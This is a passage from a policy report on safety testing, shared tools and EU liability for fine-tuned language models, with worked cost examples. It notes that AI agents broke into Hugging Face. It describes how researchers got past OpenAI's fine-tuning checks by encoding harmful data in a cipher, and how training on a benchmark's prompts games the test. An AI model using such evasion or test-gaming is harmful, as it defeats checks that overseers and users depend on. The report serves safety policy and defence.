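| Twice as many uploads | 94,000 | $9.88 | $929,000 |
| Ten minutes on an H100 instead of an hour | 47,000 | $4.15 | $195,000 |
| 3,000 prompts instead of 300 | 47,000 | $36.88 | $1.73 million |
| A person reads six false alarms per model | 47,000 | $19.88 | $934,000 |
| Fine-tunes only, without compressed copies | 13,000 | $9.88 | $128,000 |
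| Only models with 200 or more downloads | 6,800 | $9.88 | $67,000 |

If the test is short, the total cost depends mainly on how many models are tested. Faster computing would cut the cost by a little more than half, while testing only models with at least 200 downloads would cut it by 86%. The figure for fine-tunes is the least certain because it assumes that 5 in every 18 new models are fine-tunes, as in the small Granite family that Laufer and colleagues examined.

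Testing models only after 200 downloads would save the most money, but some people would get an unsafe model before the hub had tested it. A hub could instead test fine-tunes at upload and skip compressed copies until they became popular.

Reading false alarms would double the cost and take about 9,400 hours a month, the work of nearly 60 full-time employees. The hub could avoid most of this by ignoring small differences between a model and its parent. If the judge wrongly flags six answers from each, the comparison still shows no change. People would need to read answers only when the model's flag rate was much higher than its parent's, say by ten percentage points.

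Hugging Face can afford $5.6 million a year, particularly with Nvidia as its owner. A smaller hub would have fewer models to test, but it would still need people to build and maintain the system.

### Services that fine-tune for customers

A fine-tuning service has access to both the training data and the finished model, so it can compare the model's refusals before and after training. A single company that does this could protect the customers of thousands of startups that have no safety staff.

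Fine-tuning services already run some checks, but determined customers can evade them. The researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 got past OpenAI's checks by writing the harmful requests and answers in a code that the model learned during training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers weakened models' safeguards through such services.

Checking the data is also a poor defence against accidents, because even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The startup's customer-service conversations would pass the check, so the service would have to test the finished model as well.

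Such a test would add about $10 to the startup's $100 training run, and including safety examples in the data would add another $11. The service could do both by default, report the results to the customer and offer an alternative to customers with a good reason to want a model that refuses less, such as a company that sells software to crime novelists. It would already know the parent model and have the hardware running, so it could test more cheaply than a hub.

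A service that lets customers download the finished parameters loses control of them. Close checks may also require employees to read confidential medical records or legal documents, so a hospital might prefer to train an open-weight model on its own machines. A service rarely knows how its customers' products work, so it usually can't check whether the startup's assistant gives order details only to the right people.

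### Drawbacks of relying on hubs

A hub that faces penalties for hosting harmful models, and earns little from any one model, has good reason to remove too many. Civitai's ban covered all models of real people, apparently including those that people had made of themselves. Closing whole accounts can be just as crude. One of the three accounts that made the largest number of compressed copies of uncensored models had also published more than 25,000 other models, which would disappear if Hugging Face closed the account.

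Researchers also need models without refusals. Yoon and colleagues used them to measure how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness to speakers of different languages. A hub could restrict such models to identified users instead of deleting them, although this would make anonymous research harder.

Hubs and payment companies can also end up making rules without being elected to. Civitai's users lost legal content because of a commercial negotiation. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate kinds of content that its policy doesn't list. The sale to Nvidia adds a conflict of interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models and could benefit from favouring some models over others. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's hardware. Uploaders can appeal to Hugging Face or take a dispute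 to a certified outside body, but a hobbyist is unlikely to spend much time defending a free adapter.

A hub that publishes test results without removing models avoids many of these problems. Honest fine-tuners would learn about accidental damage and could repair it, and they would have little reason to move elsewhere. People who publish uncensored models might welcome a bad score as advertising, so a hub would still need to restrict or remove the most dangerous models.

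But labels can mislead. A green tick might persuade the startup to skip its own tests, even though a short test can miss rare failures and covers only some kinds of harm. Users might also see that a model passed a scan for malicious code and assume that it refuses harmful requests. A hub would do better to publish the test's name, date and numerical results, for example that a model answered 40 of 300 harmful prompts in English and its parent answered two.

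## Can shared public tools do the work for small teams?

Free tools already do most of the work of building a safety test, but a small team still has to decide what its model should refuse, read the doubtful answers and choose whether to release. The tools are also weaker in languages other than English and in specialist fields, and none of them covers the rules of a particular business.

### Why each team would build too little alone

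A set of test prompts is expensive to write but almost free to copy. Suppose a set costs F to build and is worth b to each of n teams. A team acting alone will pay for it only if b is greater than F, but the teams gain as a group whenever n × b is greater than F.

The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. If a comparable set for customer-service assistants were worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 startups, it would be worth $5 million to them in total, but no startup would build it alone. They could split the bill at $200 each, but each would do better by waiting for the others to pay. A company could build the set and sell it, but the price would exclude some hobbyists even though serving them would cost nothing. Economists call something like this a public good and usually recommend paying for it collectively.

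Jernite argues in *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, a Hugging Face article, that small developers have further difficulties because companies often treat safety tools as a competitive advantage and ready-made tools may not suit a small project.

Some large companies give away tools that they built for themselves. The French AI company Mistral made Shieldstral, a small guard model, to screen its own training data and moderate its own products, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. Publishing it cost Mistral little extra. But large companies may never need a set of Thai prompts about parcel deliveries, so releases like this won't cover everything small teams need.

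### The main tools

Inspect is software for testing AI models, made by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *Inspect* explains that each test has three parts: a table of prompts with marking guidance, a "solver" that gets answers from the model, and a "scorer" that marks them. The software works with models on the user's own machine as well as commercial services, and it comes with over 200 ready-made tests. Outside contributors wrote many of these tests in a project that the institute began with two partner organisations, as Allaire describes in *Announcing Inspect Evals*.

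AILuminate is a standard test for chat models from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades a model mainly by comparing its rate of harmful answers with that of a reference system. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists fine-tuners among the test's intended users. They can run a demo version with 1,200 prompts or a practice version with 12,000. The official test uses secret prompts and a private judge, and it requires the model to be available through a hosting service or an API, a connection that lets other software send it prompts.

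Singapore's Project Moonshot combines ready-made tests with red-teaming. Its Starter Kit addresses five risks, including data leakage, which is the one closest to the startup's worry about customers' orders. A team testing its own model has to write a short piece of connecting code. IMDA's *moonshot cicd* describes a version that runs automatically whenever a team updates its software, which would suit a startup with 17 releases a year. (IMDA is the Singapore government agency that launched the project.)

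ROOST is a non-profit that builds free safety software for online platforms. According to its *Safety for Everyone*, its two main programs are Osprey, which applies rules to detect abuse, and Coop, which organises content for human reviewers. Both suit a social network better than the startup. Fine-tuners will get more from ROOST's model community, which offers open guard models and examples of well-written safety policies.

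Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, checks text and images against a list of 14 categories and labels them safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies a policy that the user writes, and shows its reasoning. The startup could write a rule against revealing an order before the customer has given the order number and email address. This flexibility takes more computing and time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

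| Tool | Who pays | Licence | Skill and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | British government | MIT | Basic Python; a graphics card for local models |
| AILuminate | MLCommons and its sponsors | Apache 2.0 for the software, CC BY 4.0 for the demo prompts, restricted for the rest | Basic Python; an account with a hosting company |
| Moonshot | Singapore's government, through IMDA | Open source | Python; connecting code for a private model |
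| ROOST's Osprey and Coop | Founding partners, including Google and OpenAI | Open source | A developer and a server |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Community License | A graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | A graphics card with 16 GB of memory; care in writing the policy |

The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use and change the software, including for profit. Meta uses its own licence, so a business should read the conditions first.

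### One release, before and after fine-tuning

Suppose the startup has fine-tuned its 8-billion-parameter model on new support conversations. One of its developers tests the result as follows:

1. She rents an H100, installs Inspect and checks that it can run both the original model and the new one.
2. She prepares 1,500 prompts with marking guidance. They consist of AILuminate's 1,200 demo prompts, 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 50 of her own in which a caller tries to get somebody else's order details.
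3. She runs all 1,500 through both models with identical settings, and a judge model marks the answers.
4. She opens Inspect's log viewer, reads the flagged answers and corrects the judge's mistakes.
5. She repairs the model by retraining it with general safety examples, then repeats the test.

The results below are invented, but the rise in harmful answers is of a size that Cao and colleagues often saw.

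| Result | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 1,200 general prompts | 18 (1.5%) | 168 (14.0%) | 24 (2.0%) |
| Refusals of 250 harmless prompts | 10 (4.0%) | 3 (1.2%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Order details disclosed in 50 attempts | 2 (4%) | 9 (18%) | 8 (16%) |

Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.5 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The repair reduced that gap to half a point, which could easily be chance, and barely increased needless refusals. But it did almost nothing about the order details, which the general safety examples didn't cover.

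She therefore delays the release. She changes the startup's server, rather than retraining the model, so that the model receives an order record only after the customer has proved who they are. The model can't disclose a record it never received unless it memorised it in training, so she also checks that the support conversations contained no real customer details. She runs the 50 prompts again, finds no disclosures and releases the product. The three full tests cost about $66, the repair $11 and the last check less than $8.

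The next table compares her estimated working hours with the time she would need to build everything herself, assuming that a general prompt takes two and a half minutes to write.

| Task | Building alone | With shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,450 general prompts | 60 hours | 0 |
| Build or install the testing software | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Write marking instructions | 8 hours | 1 hour |
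| Write 50 prompts about order details | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Read flagged answers | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Find the causes, choose repairs and decide on release | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 122 hours | 19 hours |

The shared tools save 103 hours, worth $5,150 at $50 an hour. The yearly budgets calculated earlier include no cost for prompts, so this saving doesn't reduce them. Most of the remaining 19 hours require knowledge of the product. Later releases would take less time because she could reuse the prompts and the software.

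The hobbyist gains less, and a test that a hub runs for her would probably help her more.

### Harms that the tools miss

Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, according to Meta's documentation as copied in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Suppose the startup's assistant gives 10,000 replies a day, of which ten are harmful. At those rates, Llama Guard would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,100 harmless replies. Ordinary questions about deliveries would probably cause fewer false alarms than Meta's test did, but blocking every flagged reply could still annoy far more customers than it protected.

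These errors also affect testing, because AILuminate's demo version uses Llama Guard as its judge. The risk would be greater for a team that also used Llama Guard to choose its safety examples, because the repair and the test would miss the same problems. The developer in the example could avoid this by using a different judge.

Writing a policy doesn't guarantee that a guard will follow it. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The smaller model succeeded on 43.6% of texts and the larger on 46.3%. The scoring is harsh, and GPT-5 Thinking, a much more expensive model, managed only 43.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but a five-person company is unlikely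 to have those. Ponak notes that a guard may do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the rules, and then fail when a customer's rules differ.

Coverage is worse outside English. Across seven other languages, including Thai, Llama Guard 4 caught an average of only 43% of harmful answers. AILuminate's public results cover English and French. Most multilingual safety benchmarks include 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Some newer guards support more languages. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard built for Polish, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119, though that number doesn't show how accurate it is in each one.

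Specialist vocabulary can hide a harmful request. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and a general guard may fail to flag a request for ways to obscure one. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on finance, medicine and law, and had experts label 2,275 test examples. It outperformed WildGuard, a well-known general guard, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. The team built both the guard and the test, which may inflate the result. But it published the code, data and model, so the university group with the medical model could use them for free.

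### Old tests and familiar prompts

A public test becomes less informative as developers improve their models against it. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard show how an old test can miss the effects of fine-tuning. OpenAI made the smaller safeguard model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, and compared the two as chatbots, although it doesn't recommend using the safeguard model that way. On its older test, both gave safe answers to every request about violent wrongdoing. On a newer test with longer, more realistic conversations, the share of safe answers in that category fell from 74.4% to 65.7% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse in nine of the newer test's 11 categories and better in two. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results from the older test.

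Guard models may also score well on a test because they have effectively seen its prompts before. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects the public prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts may instead have been harder, and the guard's overall score of 85.3% implies there were only about 140 of them. Even so, a fall of 57 points is a good reason not to rely on a guard's published score.

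A fine-tuner can exploit the same weakness deliberately by training a model on AILuminate's practice prompts until it refuses them all. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret to prevent this, but the test is still incomplete. When MLCommons tried attacks designed to get around refusals, all 39 models did worse than on the ordinary test.

No shared tool helps much against someone who doesn't want to use it, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the test and leave out the guard.

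### Paying for upkeep

Someone has to keep replacing old prompts, and donors often prefer funding a launch to funding maintenance. Suppose a public body replaced a third of a 12,000-prompt test each year. If writing and checking each prompt took ten minutes, the 4,000 new prompts would take 667 hours and cost about $33,000 at $50 an hour. Doing this in 20 languages would cost about $670,000 a year. Specialist prompts would cost more, but the general work would cost far less than the €9.08 million that the EU offered for tests of dangerous capabilities.

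The present tools depend on a mixture of governments and companies:

- **Inspect** had a new release on 26 September 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), so it is clearly in active development.
- **Moonshot** looks less established. It is still a test version, and AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* showed only 308 users' bookmarks on GitHub in February 2026.
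- **ROOST** started with $28.5 million from its founding partners, but this includes contributions in kind as well as money.

ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is an advantage over a commercial service, which its owner can close. But a permanent licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to update the model, and a guard model that isn't updated gets less useful as attackers find new methods.

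Company funding also creates a conflict of interest when a tool is used to grade companies. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says sponsors could choose to include their models in the first public results. This isn't evidence that the grades were biased, but the conflict would matter more if a grade had legal force. Public money is better for funding official tests, and tools for languages and fields that no large company needs. Companies can reasonably keep supplying guard models if someone independent measures how well they work.

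### Whether passing a test should give legal protection

A law could create a safe harbour that protects fine-tuners who pass a named test from punishment for certain harms. The EU's AI Act has a milder version for high-risk systems, under which authorities presume that a system built to an official European standard meets the requirements that standard covers.

The best reason to offer protection is that it would give small teams certainty. A team could learn its duty from one page and meet it for about $22 a version, the price of the 1,500-prompt test above. A general duty to take "reasonable" care favours companies with lawyers. Protecting teams that find and fix faults would also remove a reason not to test. Without that protection, a startup that finds a problem creates a record that a court could later use against it, while a startup that never looked can plead ignorance.

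Opponents can point to the startup's first repair, after which the model did nearly as well as the original on the general prompts but still disclosed order details in eight of 50 attempts. Complete immunity would have let the startup release that model and left the affected customers without a remedy. Protection would also encourage teams to train for the test and stop looking for other problems.

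Existing tests also aren't ready for this role. MLCommons warns that the judge in its draft jailbreak test makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* disclaim any warranty and forbid the publication of unofficial results, so the startup couldn't show customers its demo score. Only the official test produces a grade that a company can advertise. A system counts as new after any change that affects how it works, so the startup might need 17 official tests a year.

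A limited safe harbour would keep most of the benefit. It could protect a fine-tuner from fines, but not from claims by people harmed, and only for the kinds of harm and the languages the test covered. It should apply only to the version tested, and a team should lose it if they train on the test prompts or conceal a known fault. An independent body would have to run the test with secret prompts and replace them regularly. The startup would then have a defence against a fine if its model passed and later explained how to make a bomb, but not if the model gave a stranger a customer's address.

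## Could liability or voluntary guidance replace fixed duties on fine-tuners?

Liability could replace some fixed duties on companies that sell fine-tuned models, because an injured customer usually knows whom to sue and the company has assets to lose. Liability works badly for free models, for fine-tuners with no money, and for victims who can't tell which model a criminal used. Voluntary guidance can't replace a duty because fine-tuners can too easily ignore it, but courts can use it to decide what a careful fine-tuner should have done.

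### Negligence and strict product liability

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused the injury. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in 1947. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

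B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

Testing one version with 3,000 prompts costs the startup about $187, including working time. If the test reduces the chance of a $1 million injury by one in 1,000, it prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is careless. The hobbyist's shorter test costs about $60 once she has set it up. If only a dozen people download her adapter, the test might reduce the chance of the same injury by one in a million. That would prevent $1 of expected harm, so she could reasonably skip it. With 12,000 downloads, the test would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would be careless.

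The level of care that counts as reasonable rises with the risk, so lawmakers don't have to choose a number of users or computing operations at which a duty begins. Courts seldom calculate that level explicitly, however. They also don't usually accept inexperience or lack of money as an excuse, so a small fine-tuner has a lighter duty only if its model puts fewer people at risk.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can spread the cost of accidents over all its buyers, while an injured person would have to bear the loss alone.

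### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, extends strict liability to software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

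A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a startup couldn't protect itself with a note that fine-tuning may have weakened its model's refusals. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but what that particular manufacturer knew is irrelevant. A startup that never tested its model couldn't use this defence, because ten prompts are usually enough to reveal a serious loss of refusals.

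Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

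Neither condition depends on compute, so fine-tuning that costs $2 could qualify. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. That is hard to prove for a language model because fine-tuning can change any of its answers. A fine-tuner who had tested the original model could at least show that it already gave the same harmful answer.

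The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppliers can upload the software to a public site and keep the exemption, but they lose it if they charge for the software or ask for personal data in return, unless the data serves only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for defects in it.

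### The startup and the hobbyist under the Directive

The startup develops and sells its assistant, so it is a manufacturer whether or not its fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. The hobbyist is exempt as long as she gives her adapter away under an open licence. She would probably be exempt under a more restrictive licence too, because the Directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

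| What goes wrong | Is there a claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The startup's assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her | Probably, against the startup |
| The assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger | No, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count |
| The stranger uses the address to find and attack the customer | Possibly, because the customer has suffered an injury |
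| The assistant's mistake costs a shop €5,000 in sales | No, because only people can claim, and not for purely financial losses |
| The hobbyist's free adapter encourages a user to self-harm | No |
| A company puts her adapter in a paid companion app, with the same result | Probably, against the company but not the hobbyist |

Courts may still have to settle the cases marked "probably". The Directive excludes mere information, such as the text of an e-book, and a company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. This argument looks weak because the Directive explicitly includes AI systems, but a court could accept it.

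The Directive does not cover the startup's most likely accident, disclosing a customer's order to the wrong person. The customer would have to claim under the GDPR, which the Directive does not affect. Someone hurt by the hobbyist's adapter would have to sue under national negligence law.

### How licences and guides pass responsibility down

Upstream developers use licences to make fine-tuners responsible. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets anyone modify the model if they obey the law and follow Meta's list of prohibited uses. It also requires users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against third parties' claims over their use or distribution of the model, according to a copy ConductAtlas (2026) captured in October. If the startup's customer sued Meta over the fine-tuned model, the startup would have to cover Meta's losses.

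A European startup may not be allowed to use Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text.

Meta's documentation for Llama 4, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*, tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before release, but it sets no minimum standard for the tests. Meta also publishes safety advice in its *Responsible Use Guide*. The Llama 3.1 edition warns that Meta did no safety tuning for languages beyond the eight it supports, a warning that would be useful to a startup adapting the model to Polish. But the advice is written for capable developers. New America's *Responsible Use*, a critique from the Llama 2 period, argues that Meta places a huge amount of trust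 in downstream developers and that even well-meaning ones may struggle.

One of NVIDIA's licences goes further and ends automatically if a user reduces the effectiveness of a safety guardrail without a substantially similar one suited to the use. The clause doesn't require intent, so if trained refusals count as a guardrail, the hobbyist could lose her rights without knowing it by training on role-playing conversations. NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), which it recommends for customisation, under a different licence, so fine-tuners have to check the terms of each model.

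Licences are difficult to enforce. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that enforcement may need funding. Licences can also conflict with one another or be ambiguous. A developer has little to gain from suing a hobbyist, and strict terms may push fine-tuners towards models with fewer conditions and weaker safeguards. Licences haven't kept thousands of uncensored models off Hugging Face, the largest hub. This doesn't prove that developers ignore violations, because some of these models are based on ones whose licences allow such changes.

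An indemnity is more likely to matter because a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to use it. But it protects the upstream developer and does nothing for the injured person. The Directive forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to victims.

### Partnership on AI's voluntary guidance

Partnership on AI developed its guidance from a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. The guidance lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm from open models, and identifies who should take each one. Its term for fine-tuners is "model adapters".

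Model adapters have a leading role in only one of the 15, safety measures for a particular use, which they share with the developers of applications. For the startup, this could mean a filter that blocks other customers' order details. Adapters have a supporting role in seven more:

- filtering training data
- testing for safety and misuse
- giving guidance to the next developer
- preserving or strengthening the original safeguards
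- monitoring use
- providing a way to report incidents
- setting policies for withdrawing a model and responding to incidents

This division roughly matches one based on the costs of testing and repair. Partnership on AI also recognises that small organisations may struggle to pay for these measures, and it wants policymakers to distinguish recklessness from deliberate misuse.

The voluntary guidance names no standard test or passing score, so a fine-tuner can't tell when it has done enough. It also has no penalties. It may matter legally mainly in negligence cases, where a court could ask why a company ignored a widely accepted precaution. More specific guidance would help both the court and the fine-tuner.

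### Fine-tuners who can't pay and victims who can't sue

Liability gives people a reason to be careful only if they have something to lose. Suppose the startup has $100,000 in assets and its assistant causes the $1 million injury. It would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages. The $187 test would still prevent $1,000 of expected harm but save the startup only $100, so a startup that cared only about money would skip it. Most of the victim's losses would also go uncompensated. The Directive lets member states set up compensation funds for such cases, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

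Tracing the harm is a separate problem. A customer injured by the startup's assistant knows which shop she was using, and the shop knows who supplied the assistant. But someone who loses their savings to a scammer doesn't know which of thousands of uncensored models wrote the messages. The Directive makes proof easier in complex cases, but that doesn't help a victim who can't name a defendant. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose. It must also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the damage, if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

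Uncertainty about liability may also deter careful people most. The university group might ask a lawyer about publishing its model, learn that nobody can rule out a negligence claim, and keep the model private. This wouldn't deter someone who publishes uncensored models under a false name, because they never ask a lawyer. The Directive's exemption reduces the fear of being sued, but only for claims under the Directive.

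Finally, a court acts only after someone has been hurt, and no payment could make up for a pandemic. The draft American SAFE AI Act would therefore combine liability with government testing before release.

### Insurance and claims against larger firms

Insurance partly solves the problem of fine-tuners who can't pay. An insurer that covers the whole $1 million has $1,000 at stake in each test, or $17,000 over the startup's 17 yearly releases. Testing them all costs about $3,200, so the insurer would have good reason to demand the tests, or to charge much more to a startup that refused. Law firms already advise companies to prepare. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* tells them to improve their insurance, contracts and documentation.

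A five-person startup may not find affordable cover, however. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. A flaw in one popular model could also lead to claims against hundreds of its fine-tuners at once, which is much harder to insure than unrelated accidents. The Directive requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report isn't due until December 2030. Compulsory insurance would itself be a fixed duty, and someone would have to decide which fine-tuners it applied to.

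Compensation can also come from a larger company. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others. A customer injured by the startup's assistant could therefore sue the upstream developer as the maker of a defective component.

The upstream developer might reply that its model was safe at release and that the startup's training caused the defect. Manufacturers normally aren't liable for defects that arise later. But this defence fails if the defect comes from a modification within the manufacturer's control, and the Directive's definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open licences expressly permit modification, so a court could hold a commercial developer liable for accidents involving derivatives it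 has never seen, which would give the developer a reason to stop publishing models. The court might instead decide that a general licence isn't the kind of consent lawmakers had in mind.

The Directive also gives small software makers some protection against larger customers. If a washing machine manufacturer builds the startup's assistant into its product, the two companies can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't reclaim from the startup any compensation it pays. The agreement is valid only if the startup, counted together with any partner and linked companies, was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. An injured person can still sue the startup directly, and a large manufacturer doesn't have to sign.

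### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the Product Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, it would have helped victims through duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of fault. Under such a presumption, the defendant would have had to disprove fault once the victim had established certain facts.

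The Commission dropped the proposed AI liability directive in 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Fault-based claims therefore depend on each country's own law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Parliament was divided, and its consumer protection committee had called the proposal redundant alongside the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive and criticised its lack of market data (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*).

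*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends replacing both approaches for high-risk AI with strict liability for a single responsible operator. Victims would no longer have to work out which company in the supply chain caused the defect. The startup's customer-service assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk, so the proposal wouldn't change its customers' legal position.

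Calls to revive the directive grew after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a parliamentary debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake". The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, the article reports. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), the Commission blamed national governments for blocking the proposal. In the same article, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, points out that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

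The debate was mostly about large AI companies, but a revived directive could affect fine-tuners too. It might help someone hurt by the hobbyist's free adapter, which the Product Liability Directive exempts, by making the hobbyist's carelessness easier to prove. It would also give the hobbyist more reason to keep a record of her tests, but it wouldn't give her the money to pay damages.
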